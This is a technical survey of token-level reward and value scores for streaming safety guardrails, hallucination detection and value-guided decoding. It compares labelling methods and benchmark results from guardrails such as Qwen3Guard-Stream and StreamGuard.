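# Token-level reward signals for guardrails and value-guided search: what they add to scoring whole responses

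## What a token-level score measures

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special end marker. The prefix is the part of the response written so far. Below, x is the prompt, y is a finished response of T tokens, and y_1…y_t is the prefix that ends at token t. The base model is the language model that writes the response, with its weights unchanged.

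Developers often judge a response only once, when it is complete. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a number, takes the prompt and the whole response and returns one response-level score. In the notation of *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the reward is zero at every step except the one that produces the end marker. In an example from *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), someone asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, the model answers with a sentence that begins "Yes", and the reward model returns 0.8. The end marker receives the whole 0.8 and the word "Yes" receives nothing, even though it practically settled the answer.

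A token-level score is a number assigned to each token, computed from the prompt and the response up to and including that token (the prefix). One of the two main uses of these scores at inference time is stopping a response. A guardrail is a classifier, outside the base model or attached to it, that can block or halt the output. If the response is streamed, meaning the user sees it as the model writes it, the guardrail has to work from prefixes. *FreoStream* (2026) describes a streaming guardrail as producing a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block) at each token. The distinction matters because the same judgement can be used with quite different rules for acting.

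The other use is steering, changing what the base model writes next so that the response ends better. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out that blocking does not determine what the model should have written instead. Steering needs a score that can rank candidate tokens before anything has gone wrong, which not every token-level score can do.

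### Three quantities under one name

Researchers use "token-level score", or "token-level reward", for three quantities that answer different questions:

- The boundary label: is the prefix already harmful?
- The value: how will the response probably end, if the base model carries on from here?
- The reward share: how much did this token contribute to the final score?

The boundary label marks every token before the onset as safe and every token from the onset on as unsafe. The onset is the first point at which the response contains harmful content. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) places it at the first character of the earliest span that makes a response unsafe under the policy in force. Each label applies to the whole prefix ending at that token, because harm usually comes from how words combine, so a single token rarely has a stable label of its own. For this reason,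 the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) locates the onset by judging progressively longer prefixes, sentence by sentence. *Kelp* (2025) states that once a prefix is unsafe, later tokens should not turn a guardrail's verdict back to safe.

A value is a forecast, and it can rise again after falling. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) bases its guardrail, StreamGuard, on this kind of forecast. StreamGuard scores a prefix by how harmful its likely continuations are, whether or not the prefix itself contains anything objectionable. A reward share is assigned in retrospect, by dividing a result among the tokens that led to it. So far, reward shares have mainly been used in training, to determine which tokens the learning algorithm encourages.

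The three scores differ on an opening from Lenin and colleagues: "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The model may go on to refuse, give a textbook overview, or write out a procedure. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of continuations end harmlessly just before the word "first", that "first" lowers this to 70% because it signals a series of steps, and that "need" leaves it unchanged. At "need", the boundary label is "safe", because the text so far wouldn't help anyone make anything. The value is 0.70. The reward share is zero, because the drop came at "first", whose share is −0.10.

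Each of these is correct for what it measures, but they call for different actions. A guardrail that acts on the boundary label lets the opening through. A guardrail that halts whenever the value falls below 0.75 stops the opening, which blocks the seven in ten continuations that are harmless along with the three that are harmful. The reward share would be a poor trigger by itself, because it is zero at "need" even though the danger is as high as it was one word earlier.

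Real classifiers can fall in between, depending on the labels they learn from. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a small classifier on the language model's internal activations, learns from one label per exchange, so at each token it has to predict the verdict on text it hasn't seen yet, which makes it partly a forecaster. But its training gives almost no weight to tokens where it currently predicts "harmless", which probably makes its early scores differ from a true value. Copying the final label onto every prefix with equal weight is also flawed, according to Kavumba and colleagues, because it marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful response.

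### The value and its zero expected change

Let r(x, y) be the final score of a finished response, 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. The value after token t is

V_t = E[r(x, y) | x, y_1…y_t],

the average final score over all the ways the base model might finish the response, each weighted by its probability. With a 0/1 score this is just the probability that the response ends safely. (Kavumba and colleagues average harmfulness, so their scores run the other way and high is bad.) Before the first token there is V_0, the base model's average score on the prompt. *Le Critique* (2026) identifies it with the expected baseline, the typical reward that training algorithms subtract before they decide whether a response did well.

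Once the model has sampled its end marker as the last token, only one finished response is possible, so the average covers only that response and V_T = r(x, y).

In between, the value moves, but under the base model its expected change at every step is zero. To see why, take the prefix y_1…y_(t−1). The base model draws the next token v with some probability π(v) and then continues. Averaging the final score over everything that might follow gives the same result as averaging first over what might follow each v, and then over v:

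V_(t−1) = Σ_v π(v) · V(x, y_1…y_(t−1), v).

The right-hand side is the expected value of V_t, so the sequence of values is a martingale. A single token can still change the value a lot. If the value is 0.85 and a token with probability 0.1 would drop it to 0.30, the other tokens must lead to about 0.91 on average, because 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy model that writes a, b or c with equal probability at each step. A response scores 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. For five-letter responses, the expected score before any letter is written, V_0, is (2/3)^5, or about 0.132. A first letter of a or b raises the value to (2/3)^4, about 0.198, and a c drops it to zero permanently. The average over the three possible first letters is two thirds of 0.198, which is again 0.132. This expected score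 differs from the best score still reachable, which reinforcement learning often also calls a value. At the start, the best reachable score is 1 because some responses contain no c, but the base model produces such a response only about 13% of the time.

V_t is defined under the base model. If steering changes the token probabilities to favour high-value tokens, this value will tend to rise as the response is generated, as intended. An estimate learned from data may also drift, and Einbinder and colleagues warn that replacing V_t with such an estimate can break the martingale property and any guarantee that depends on it. StreamGuard also departs from the definition because its training targets average over continuations from four different language models. Its score is therefore a value for that mixture and only approximately one for whichever model it guards.

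### How the changes add up

Since V_T = r, the changes in value over a response have a fixed sum:

(V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (V_T − V_(T−1)) = V_T − V_0 = r − V_0.

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels.

Suppose a five-token response has a 0.90 chance of ending safely after its first token, then 0.85, 0.30, 0.25 and 0 after the next four. V_0, the chance before the first token, is also 0.90 because the first token is a bland opener that gives no information about what follows. The harmful content appears only with the fifth token.

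| Token | Value V_t | Change V_t − V_(t−1) | Boundary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | safe |
| 2 | 0.85 | −0.05 | safe |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.55 | safe |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.05 | safe |
| 5 | 0 | −0.25 | harmful |

The changes sum to −0.90, which is r − V_0 with r = 0. About three fifths of the drop occurs at token 3, two tokens before the onset. If the same prompt had led to a harmless response, the changes would have summed to +0.10, a small gain because a harmless response was already likely. Nine harmless responses at +0.10 and one harmful response at −0.90 sum to zero, so the average over responses is zero too.

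These changes are the most natural candidates for each token's share of the reward. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reinforcement learning result that the optimal way to spread a delayed reward is to give each step the difference between successive values. Similarly, Li and colleagues run an ordinary reward model on every prefix and credit each token with the rise or fall in the score. The intermediate scores cancel, so the shares sum to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. The prompt's score is the same for all responses to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

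The differences between successive numbers in any list add up to the last number minus the first. This is true even of the scores a reward model gives to half-sentences it was never trained on, so the sum is not evidence that the shares are right. Zero expected change is a stricter requirement. Suppose that each share depends only on the prompt and the prefix ending at its token, that it averages zero over the base model's choice of that token, and that the shares of every response sum to r − V_0. When this total is averaged over the base model's continuations of a prefix ending at token t, the later shares average to zero and r averages to V_t, so the shares up to token t must sum to V_t − V_0. This holds at every t, so each share must be V_t − V_(t−1).

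Published methods use different rules to assign reward to tokens, so the same token can have several reward shares, all correctly calculated. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) weights tokens by their relevance to a particular reward, which changes how a response's credit is distributed but not the total. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) adds a token reward to the credit the whole response earned, and its formula doesn't keep the total fixed.

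Value changes are more useful when the underlying value estimates are more accurate. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using V_t − V_(t−1) as the only signal for each token. The model scored 11.5% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, with ordinary value estimates and 29.3% with improved ones. When the training signal relied on the final outcome instead, both kinds of estimate gave about 17%. The researchers improved the estimates by showing the estimator other finished attempts at the same prompt, with their scores. A guardrail watching a live response would not normally have those attempts.

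### Where measured values fall

Most direct measurements of value come from mathematics, where a program can check the answer and r is 1 if it is correct. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 continuations after each token of a response and looked for drops in the success rate too large to be sampling noise. In one response to an AIME problem, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at a single token and later from 0.44 to 0.16. It then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself, and the final answer was correct. Neither drop occurred at the arithmetic error. Of 358 responses with at least one such drop, 32% still reached the right answer.

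The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, had already observed that the tokens with the largest effect on success are often not mistakes. In its example, two ways of clearing fractions from an equation are equally valid, but the model succeeds more often with one of them. Still, the drops do seem to mark turning points. Ko and colleagues took wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B to school-level problems and had the model continue from the first drop. It succeeded 60% of the time when they removed the token at the drop and 23% when they kept it.

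So a sharp fall in value is a good sign of where to intervene, but weak evidence that the text already contains anything wrong. To justify halting a particular response, a reviewer needs the boundary label.

### Counting errors

Whichever score a guardrail uses, people compare its decisions with the true labels of finished responses. Recall is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), one model that detects refusals has a precision of 83.3%, a recall of 98.4% and an F1 of 90.2%.

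The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that a guardrail stops at any point. It counts responses rather than tokens because one wrong halt spoils the whole response. The equivalent error in steering is altering a response that would have been safe if left alone, which Einbinder and colleagues call an unnecessary intervention.

F1 does not measure false alarms when every response in the test is harmful. StreamGuard's largest version has an F1 of 97.5% on a test of 813 responses, but all of them are harmful, so its precision is automatically 100% and its F1 depends only on its recall, which is 95.1%. On a separate set of harmless responses whose wording resembles unsafe ones, it wrongly flagged 4.5%. False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the kind of harmless text tested. The larger SingProbe guardrail flagged about 0.01% of responses to ordinary mathematics, coding and general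 questions, which are a much easier set.

Precision also depends on how rare harmful responses are. If 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a guardrail with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 95 harmful responses and 99 harmless ones, so about half of its halts are wrong. None of these measures accounts for timing, so a guardrail that flags a response only after the user has read the harmful passage is still counted as correct.

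## When scoring tokens can beat scoring finished responses

A token-level score is usually harder to train and serve than a response-level one, but there are three possible reasons to use it. It is available midway through a response, so a system can act before the response ends. It can show where a response goes wrong. It can also forecast failure, so a system can avoid using computation on responses it would later throw away.

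A deployment may need only to locate a problem or only to catch it early. A fact-checking tool has to show which date is doubtful, but it can do so long after the model has finished writing. A streaming guardrail has to catch a problem while the model is still writing.

None of the three matters if the response is already complete and someone only has to decide whether to show it, or which of several to keep. The value then equals the final score, so the earlier values add nothing to an accurate response-level score. Using them could even do harm. For example, ranking finished responses by their lowest value would mark down the competition answer in which Ko and colleagues saw the model recover from a sharp drop and finish correctly. In practice, though, response-level scorers make mistakes, and token scores may contain evidence they missed.

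The benefit of acting early depends on who sees the text and when. Suppose a 600-token response turns harmful after token 200 and a guardrail halts it at token 220. In a streaming chat, the user sees 20 harmful tokens instead of 400. If the operator holds every response back until it is complete, a response-level score protects the user just as well, and halting early only saves the compute needed to generate the last 380 tokens. Holding responses back makes users wait, while halting early can make the guardrail less accurate because it decides on less evidence.

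### Finding the fault

Long factual answers often mix true and false statements, and one score for the whole answer doesn't show a reader which names and dates to check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag hallucinated (plausible but false) entities such as names, dates and citations. They chose entities over whole claims because an entity occupies a definite run of tokens, while a claim may not be checkable until its sentence ends.

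The labels come from long, detailed answers written by language models. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in these answers and searched the web for evidence. If an entity had no support, each of its tokens was labeled as hallucinated. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the base model's activations at a layer near the output and converts it into a probability of hallucination for each token. In a phrase like "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so the training gradually shifts its emphasis from all the tokens of an entity to the highest-scoring one. The tests also score each entity by its highest-scoring token.

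The researchers compared the probes with three uncertainty measures that need no labels. Perplexity is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it chose, and entropy is high when it spread its probability over many tokens. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. The adapted probe also adds small trainable matrices to the base model's layers. These can change the model's output, but an extra penalty during training kept that change close to zero with little loss of accuracy.

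| Test | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

This is better evidence that trained probes beat untrained uncertainty measures than that token-level scores beat response-level ones. Perplexity and entropy are also computed from individual tokens, and none of the three baselines used labelled data. On trivia answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92). The probes' advantage is clearest on long answers and seems to depend on long training examples, since probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones.

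The mathematics solutions have no entities to score, so Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token. The result was a fairly good response-level score, which shows that token scores can still help with a finished response when no accurate response-level score is available.

A reader using these flags would still have a lot to check. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the adapted probe catches 72% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. In an answer with 36 real entities and 4 invented ones, it would raise about three correct flags and nearly four false ones. Some of the apparent mistakes may be labelling errors, since a human checker agreed with the automatic labels on only 84% of 50 entities. The approach also struggles with false relationships, such as a real book credited to the wrong real author, because the sentence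 contains no invented entity.

Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to stop the model while it was answering short factual questions. As soon as any token's score crossed a threshold, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". Without this monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made it attempt fewer questions and get a larger share of those right. But applying the same rule after the answer was complete would have rejected exactly the same answers, because the highest token score crosses the threshold whenever any token's score does. So the experiment shows that the scores are informative, but not that acting on them early helps much.

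Other detectors look for errors in reasoning. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained small models to mark the faulty tokens in mathematical solutions. Scoring whole steps requires dividing a solution into steps first, which is difficult when the text has no clear boundaries. On incorrect solutions to a standard set of problems, their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a token-level F1 of 63.6%, measured against marks from GPT-5 and o3. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times larger, reached 55.1%, and o4-mini reached 71.4%. But the small detector also flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B.

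Hallucinated tokens come in runs, so the surrounding text helps to find them. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) studied answers based on supplied documents. The next token was hallucinated 90% of the time after a hallucinated token and 0.6% of the time after a sound one. A network that read the whole sequence reached an AUC of 0.840 on individual tokens, compared with 0.765 for a network of similar size that scored each token separately. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) similarly smooths its scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label.

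Itkin's network reads in both directions, so it scores a token partly by what comes after it. A tool that highlights errors in a finished answer can do this, but a streaming guardrail can't. If a deployment only needs to locate errors, it may be better to wait until the response is finished and then score each token using the whole response.

### Spending less on responses that fail

A base model may be able to produce a correct response but rarely do so. The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, which generates whole responses and checks each one until one passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability V_0, this takes 1/V_0 attempts on average.

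Rohatgi and colleagues describe how much sampling this takes with a coverage number. Let π(y | x) be the base model's probability of writing response y, and let π*(y | x) be the probability of y among successful responses only. The sequence-level coverage is the largest ratio π*(y | x) / π(y | x) over all responses. When the final score is 0 or 1, conditioning on success divides each successful response's probability by V_0, so the ratio for each is 1/V_0, which is also the expected number of attempts.

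Exact values allow a system to select one token at a time instead. Among successful responses that begin with a given prefix, the next token is v with probability

π*(v) = π(v) · V(prefix, v) / V(prefix).

The ratio π*(v) / π(v) is the new value divided by the old one. The per-token coverage is the largest value of this ratio over all prefixes and tokens, and the computation needed to sample this way grows roughly as the coverage times the length of the response.

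The two numbers can be very far apart. Along a successful response of T tokens, the per-token ratios multiply:

(V_1 / V_0) · (V_2 / V_1) · … · (V_T / V_(T−1)) = V_T / V_0 = 1 / V_0.

If every ratio is 2, rejection sampling of whole responses needs 2^T attempts, while selecting token by token needs about 2T draws.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case. A model generates a response token by token, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the all-zeros response is correct. For 20 tokens, rejection sampling needs 2^20 (1,048,576) whole responses on average, or about 21 million token draws. With a perfect verifier, which accepts a prefix only if a correct response can still follow, the system can redraw each token until the verifier accepts it. Each position then takes two draws on average, so the whole response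 takes about 40.

Most of this reduction comes from keeping the correct prefix. A system that stops at the first wrong token but then starts again from nothing needs 2^21 − 2 draws on average, about 2.1 million. Stopping early cuts the number of draws by a factor of ten, and keeping the correct prefix cuts it by a further factor of 50,000. A guardrail that halts a bad response and has the model start over gets only the reduction from stopping early.

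A verifier of this kind only checks whether success is still possible, which can distort the mix of responses. For example, if a response consists of three binary choices and must include at least one 0, seven responses qualify, and each should be equally likely. The verifier rules out only "111", so a response that starts with "11" must end in 0. As a result, "110" comes up a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth. Weighting each choice by its exact value prevents this. The value is 1 after an initial 0 and 3/4 after an initial 1, so the system chooses 0 first four times in seven, the correct share.

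The computation a value model can save depends on how often the base model fails. If half the base model's responses succeed, it takes two attempts on average to get a success. If 99% of its responses to ordinary requests are harmless, the average number of attempts, 1/V_0, is about 1.01, so a value model can save almost nothing.

### Why good values are hard to get

All of this assumes that someone has the exact values, and computing them can be as hard as the original task. Botta and colleagues describe a problem in which the model picks weights from a list, and a response is correct if the chosen weights add up to a given total. Checking a finished selection only requires adding up its weights, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. With a perfect prefix verifier, the model could find one using at most two checks per item, so no known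 method can compute that verifier quickly in every case either.

Developers therefore learn approximate values from rollouts. The base model completes many prefixes, and a second model learns to predict the final score from the prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues note that its predictions converge to the true values with enough data and a suitable model. They do not establish when ordinary training gets close enough to be useful, and small errors can grow over a long response.

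A value model learns little from rollouts that almost never succeed. In the 20-choice task, 10,000 rollouts from the beginning have about a 1% chance of including at least one success. A model trained on 10,000 zeros will predict zero everywhere, so it can't rank tokens. Rollouts that start with 15 correct choices succeed once in 32 times, but someone has to supply those prefixes. Values are therefore often hardest to learn on the tasks where they would save the most computation.

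### Do the labels have to be step by step?

Labels for individual steps would make the 20-choice task easy, because each label would reveal whether one choice was right. They are expensive to collect, so it matters how much they help in general. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares process supervision, which records a reward at each step, with outcome supervision, which records only the total. It proves that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcomes requires more data by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

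Their method looks for step rewards whose sum matches the recorded total. The obvious worry is that a large positive error at one step could cancel a large negative error at another. But if many recorded sequences pass through the same state and then continue differently, an error before that state cannot reliably cancel whatever comes after it. The mismatch shows up in the totals. For a policy π, meaning any rule for choosing actions, the error in its estimated performance is at most of the order of

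H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded sequences, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and 1 − δ the confidence level. C measures how well the data cover π. It is the largest ratio between how often π reaches a state and takes a particular action there, and how often the recorded data do.

Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner with outcome labels needs on the order of H^4/ε² sequences to come within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps. The known lower bound with step labels is H^3/ε². The two differ by a factor of H, so a 100-step task might need about 100 times as many sequences with outcome labels, which is a large increase but far from exponential.

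These guarantees assume that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, and that C is small. The last two assumptions are doubtful for language models. When each step is a token, the state is the whole prefix, so covering every state amounts to covering every complete response, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. In the 20-choice task, C is 2 if the state records only the position, because a policy that always chooses correctly makes each right choice twice as often as random data do. If the state is the whole prefix, C is 2^20, because the completed correct response appears only about once in a million random samples.

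The form of the outcome label matters just as much. Suppose a response has 20 steps and nobody knows in advance which choice is right at each one. If the label is the number of right choices, a few dozen labelled responses are enough to work out all 20. Ren and Xie prove that if the label records only whether every choice was right, the number of sequences any learner needs can grow as 2^H, even when C is no more than 2. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 sequences before the expected shortfall from the best policy can drop below 1/8. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data. It gives a problem with only two steps where the gap between the data needed with outcome feedback and with step feedback grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the reward function.

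A safety label is also all-or-nothing, because one harmful passage makes the whole response harmful. But harmless responses are common, and developers can collect harmful ones, so both labels appear often enough to learn from. The exponential result probably matters more for difficult searches than for guardrails.

Jia and colleagues also prove that changes in value can replace step labels. If training rewards each step with the change in value under any fixed policy, the best policy is also the best under the true reward, because the changes sum to the final score minus a constant. Rewarding each step with the value itself can lead to a worse policy, because it counts the expected final score again at every step.

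A builder can get a token-level score without step labels if the response-level labels include enough successes and failures. Whether the score is worth having depends on the deployment.

| Deployment | Do token scores help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chat that streams to the user | Yes | A response-level score comes after the user has read the text |
| Operator checks each complete response before showing it | Little | An accurate response-level score protects the user equally well |
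| Tool that highlights doubtful parts of a long answer | Yes | The reader needs the location, and the tool can wait for the whole answer |
| Choice among several finished responses | Not if the response-level score is accurate | Earlier values were only forecasts of that score |
| Search for a rare correct answer, with a good value model | Yes, potentially by an exponential factor | The system keeps correct prefixes and redraws only the next token |
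| The same search when rollouts almost never succeed | Not yet | The value model has too few successes to learn from |
| Task that the base model usually gets right | Little | One or two attempts are enough |

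## Getting token labels when only whole responses are labelled

Most safety datasets have one label per response. To train a classifier that scores every token, developers have to turn that label into a training target for each prefix, and different methods produce different kinds of score. Asking people to label individual tokens doesn't solve the problem, because they often disagree about where harm begins. For the test set in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, annotators therefore marked only the first unsafe sentence.

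Suppose someone asks how people break into email accounts, and a model writes a harmful response of 100 tokens. It opens with "I can explain how these break-ins usually work" and gives a general overview up to token 40. Then it writes "To do this to your neighbour, you would first", and from token 51 it gives usable instructions. The table shows the values each method below might assign to six of these tokens. The numbers are invented, and higher values mean more harm.

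| Method | Token 1 ("I") | Token 10 (opening sentence ends) | Token 40 (overview ends) | Token 50 ("first") | Token 51 (instructions begin) | Token 60 (first instruction complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the final label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find the first harmful token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average 16 rollouts | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Construct the onset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
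| Mark harmful words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Read existing features (a score, not a label) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

### Copying the final label to every prefix

The simplest method gives every prefix the label of the whole response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the predecessor of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They started with a "constitution", a set of rules describing permitted and restricted content. A language model without harmlessness training generated requests covering those rules, along with harmful and harmless responses. They added translations and paraphrases for variety, then fine-tuned a language model, with an extra layer that outputs a number at each token, to predict the label of the whole response from each of its prefixes.

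Let ℓ be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let p_t be the classifier's predicted probability of harm after token t. The loss for an answer of T tokens is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ_(t=1…T) BCE(ℓ, p_t),

where BCE(ℓ, p) = −ℓ log p − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p).

The binary cross-entropy (BCE) is small when the prediction is close to the label. L_NTP is the standard next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. It acts as a regulariser, which makes the classifier less likely to fit quirks of the training set.

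In the example, this method labels even the word "I" as harmful. That looks like a mistake, but the classifier also trains on other answers that begin with "I". If a share q of the answers with a given beginning are harmful, the average loss at that prefix is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of the expected loss, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero at p = q, so the best prediction is the share of answers with this beginning that end up harmful. That share is a value under whatever process wrote the training data. Suppose a second answer has the same first 40 tokens but then explains how to protect an account. All its labels are 0, so together the two answers pull the score of their shared opening towards 0.5.

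This averaging works well for "I", which begins many answers. But after a few dozen tokens, almost every prefix appears only once in the training data, so its only label is a 0 or a 1. If the true risk is 0.5, either label is off by 0.5. The labels within an answer also aren't independent. In the example response, all 40 tokens up to the end of the overview get a 1, even if the response could just as easily have ended harmlessly there.

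The classifier can then only average over prefixes that it treats as similar, which takes a lot of varied data. With a small dataset, it may memorise that certain harmless openings are harmful. Kavumba and colleagues object that copied labels mark words like "The" as unsafe. This is mostly a problem of limited data, because the labels are right on average even though individual labels are very noisy.

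Sharma and colleagues also tried using the highest score so far as the prediction at each token, and found that it worked better. This matches how a streaming guardrail operates, since a guardrail can't take back a decision to stop. But a running maximum can't fall when the risk does. In the example, the risk falls from 0.50 after the opening sentence to 0.38 after the overview. To fit the lower figure, training has to push the earlier score below 0.50, so early scores will tend to understate the risk. Training may also be less stable, because the training signal from each position reaches only the highest-scoring token so far.

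### Finding the first harmful token

A classifier for boundary labels needs to know where the onset is. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic way to find it, which the Qwen team used to train its streaming guardrail, Qwen3Guard-Stream. The method starts from responses labelled unsafe or "controversial". The second label covers responses on which classifiers trained with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples disagreed. For each prefix of such a response:

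1. Several language models write continuations to the end.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the team's classifier for whole responses, judges each completed response. The prefix fails this test if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human judgements in a pilot.
3. Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose language model, judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what comes next.

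The boundary is the first token at which the prefix fails both tests. That token and all later ones get the whole response's label, and earlier tokens count as safe.

In the example, 14 of the 16 rollouts from token 50 (88%) are harmful, so the prefix fails the rollout test. But it doesn't contain any instructions yet, so the judge in step 3 passes it. The prefix first fails both tests at token 60. Without step 3, the boundary would often come too early, because language models sometimes continue harmless text with something harmful.

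The judge probably determines most of the labels. Once a prefix contains harmful content, every response completed from it does too, so an accurate classifier would flag nearly all of the rollouts. The rollout test then mainly catches harmless prefixes that the judge wrongly labels unsafe.

To produce a boundary score, Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to predict the severity label at every response token, using a cross-entropy loss averaged over the response. Where the label isn't "safe", it also learns to predict the category of harm.

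Testing every prefix this way takes a lot of compute. With 16 rollouts per prefix, a 300-token response needs 4,800 continuations. If each continuation ends at the length of the original response, the models have to generate about 720,000 tokens to label 300.

### Averaging rollouts into a soft target

StreamGuard's training also uses rollouts, but it keeps the proportion of harmful ones instead of reducing it to a yes or no. For a prefix ending at token t, Kavumba and colleagues sample M continuations. A judge model gives each completed response a harmfulness score h between 0 and 1, and the target is the average:

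v̂_t = (1/M) Σ_(m=1…M) h(x, y_1…y_t, continuation m).

If S is the set of tokens with targets and V_θ is StreamGuard's score, the loss for one response is

L = (1/|S|) Σ_(t in S) BCE(ṽ_t, V_θ(x, y_1…y_t)),

which they average over the responses in a batch. The target ṽ_t is v̂_t everywhere except at the last token, where it is the response's own label. As before, the best prediction is the average target, so StreamGuard's score estimates a value.

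Copying the final label to a prefix amounts to estimating its risk from a single rollout, the rest of the response. If a prefix has a true risk of q and the judge gives 0/1 verdicts, the standard error of an average over M independent rollouts is √(q(1 − q)/M). At q = 0.5, this is 0.5 with one rollout and 0.125 with 16. Using more rollouts therefore removes some of the noise that would otherwise have to be averaged out over a much larger dataset, but generating them takes extra compute.

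In the standard setup, Llama 3 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B each write four continuations per prefix. The judge is Qwen3Guard-8B in its strict mode, which counts controversial responses as unsafe. The researchers generated rollouts only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in their data came from such prompts. StreamGuard therefore probably learned little about harmless requests that lead to harmful answers.

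### Which choices matter for StreamGuard

Kavumba and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter guardrail with each method of building the targets. The table gives the average F1 on six sets of responses, then results on the 813 harmful responses introduced earlier. "In time" means the guardrail flagged the response by the end of its first unsafe sentence. The last column is the false-alarm rate on harmless responses worded like unsafe ones.

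| How the targets were built | Average F1 | Flagged in time | Never flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: mean of 16 rollouts from four models | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Median instead of mean | 81.2 | 90.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Maximum instead of mean | 79.0 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum instead of mean | 80.9 | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| 32 rollouts from two models | 81.1 | 90.3% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
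| Rollouts from Llama 3 8B only | 80.9 | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B only | 80.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Targets at the first 64 tokens, then every 4th | 82.0 | 92.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Targets at the first token, then every 4th | 81.1 | 93.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Targets at the first token, then every 8th | 81.9 | 93.1% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The maximum is high if even one sampled continuation is harmful. If each continuation of an opening has a 10% chance of being harmful, a sample of 16 will include at least one harmful continuation 81% of the time. Sampling more would raise that percentage, so the target partly depends on how many continuations the developer samples. The minimum is high only if every sampled continuation is harmful.

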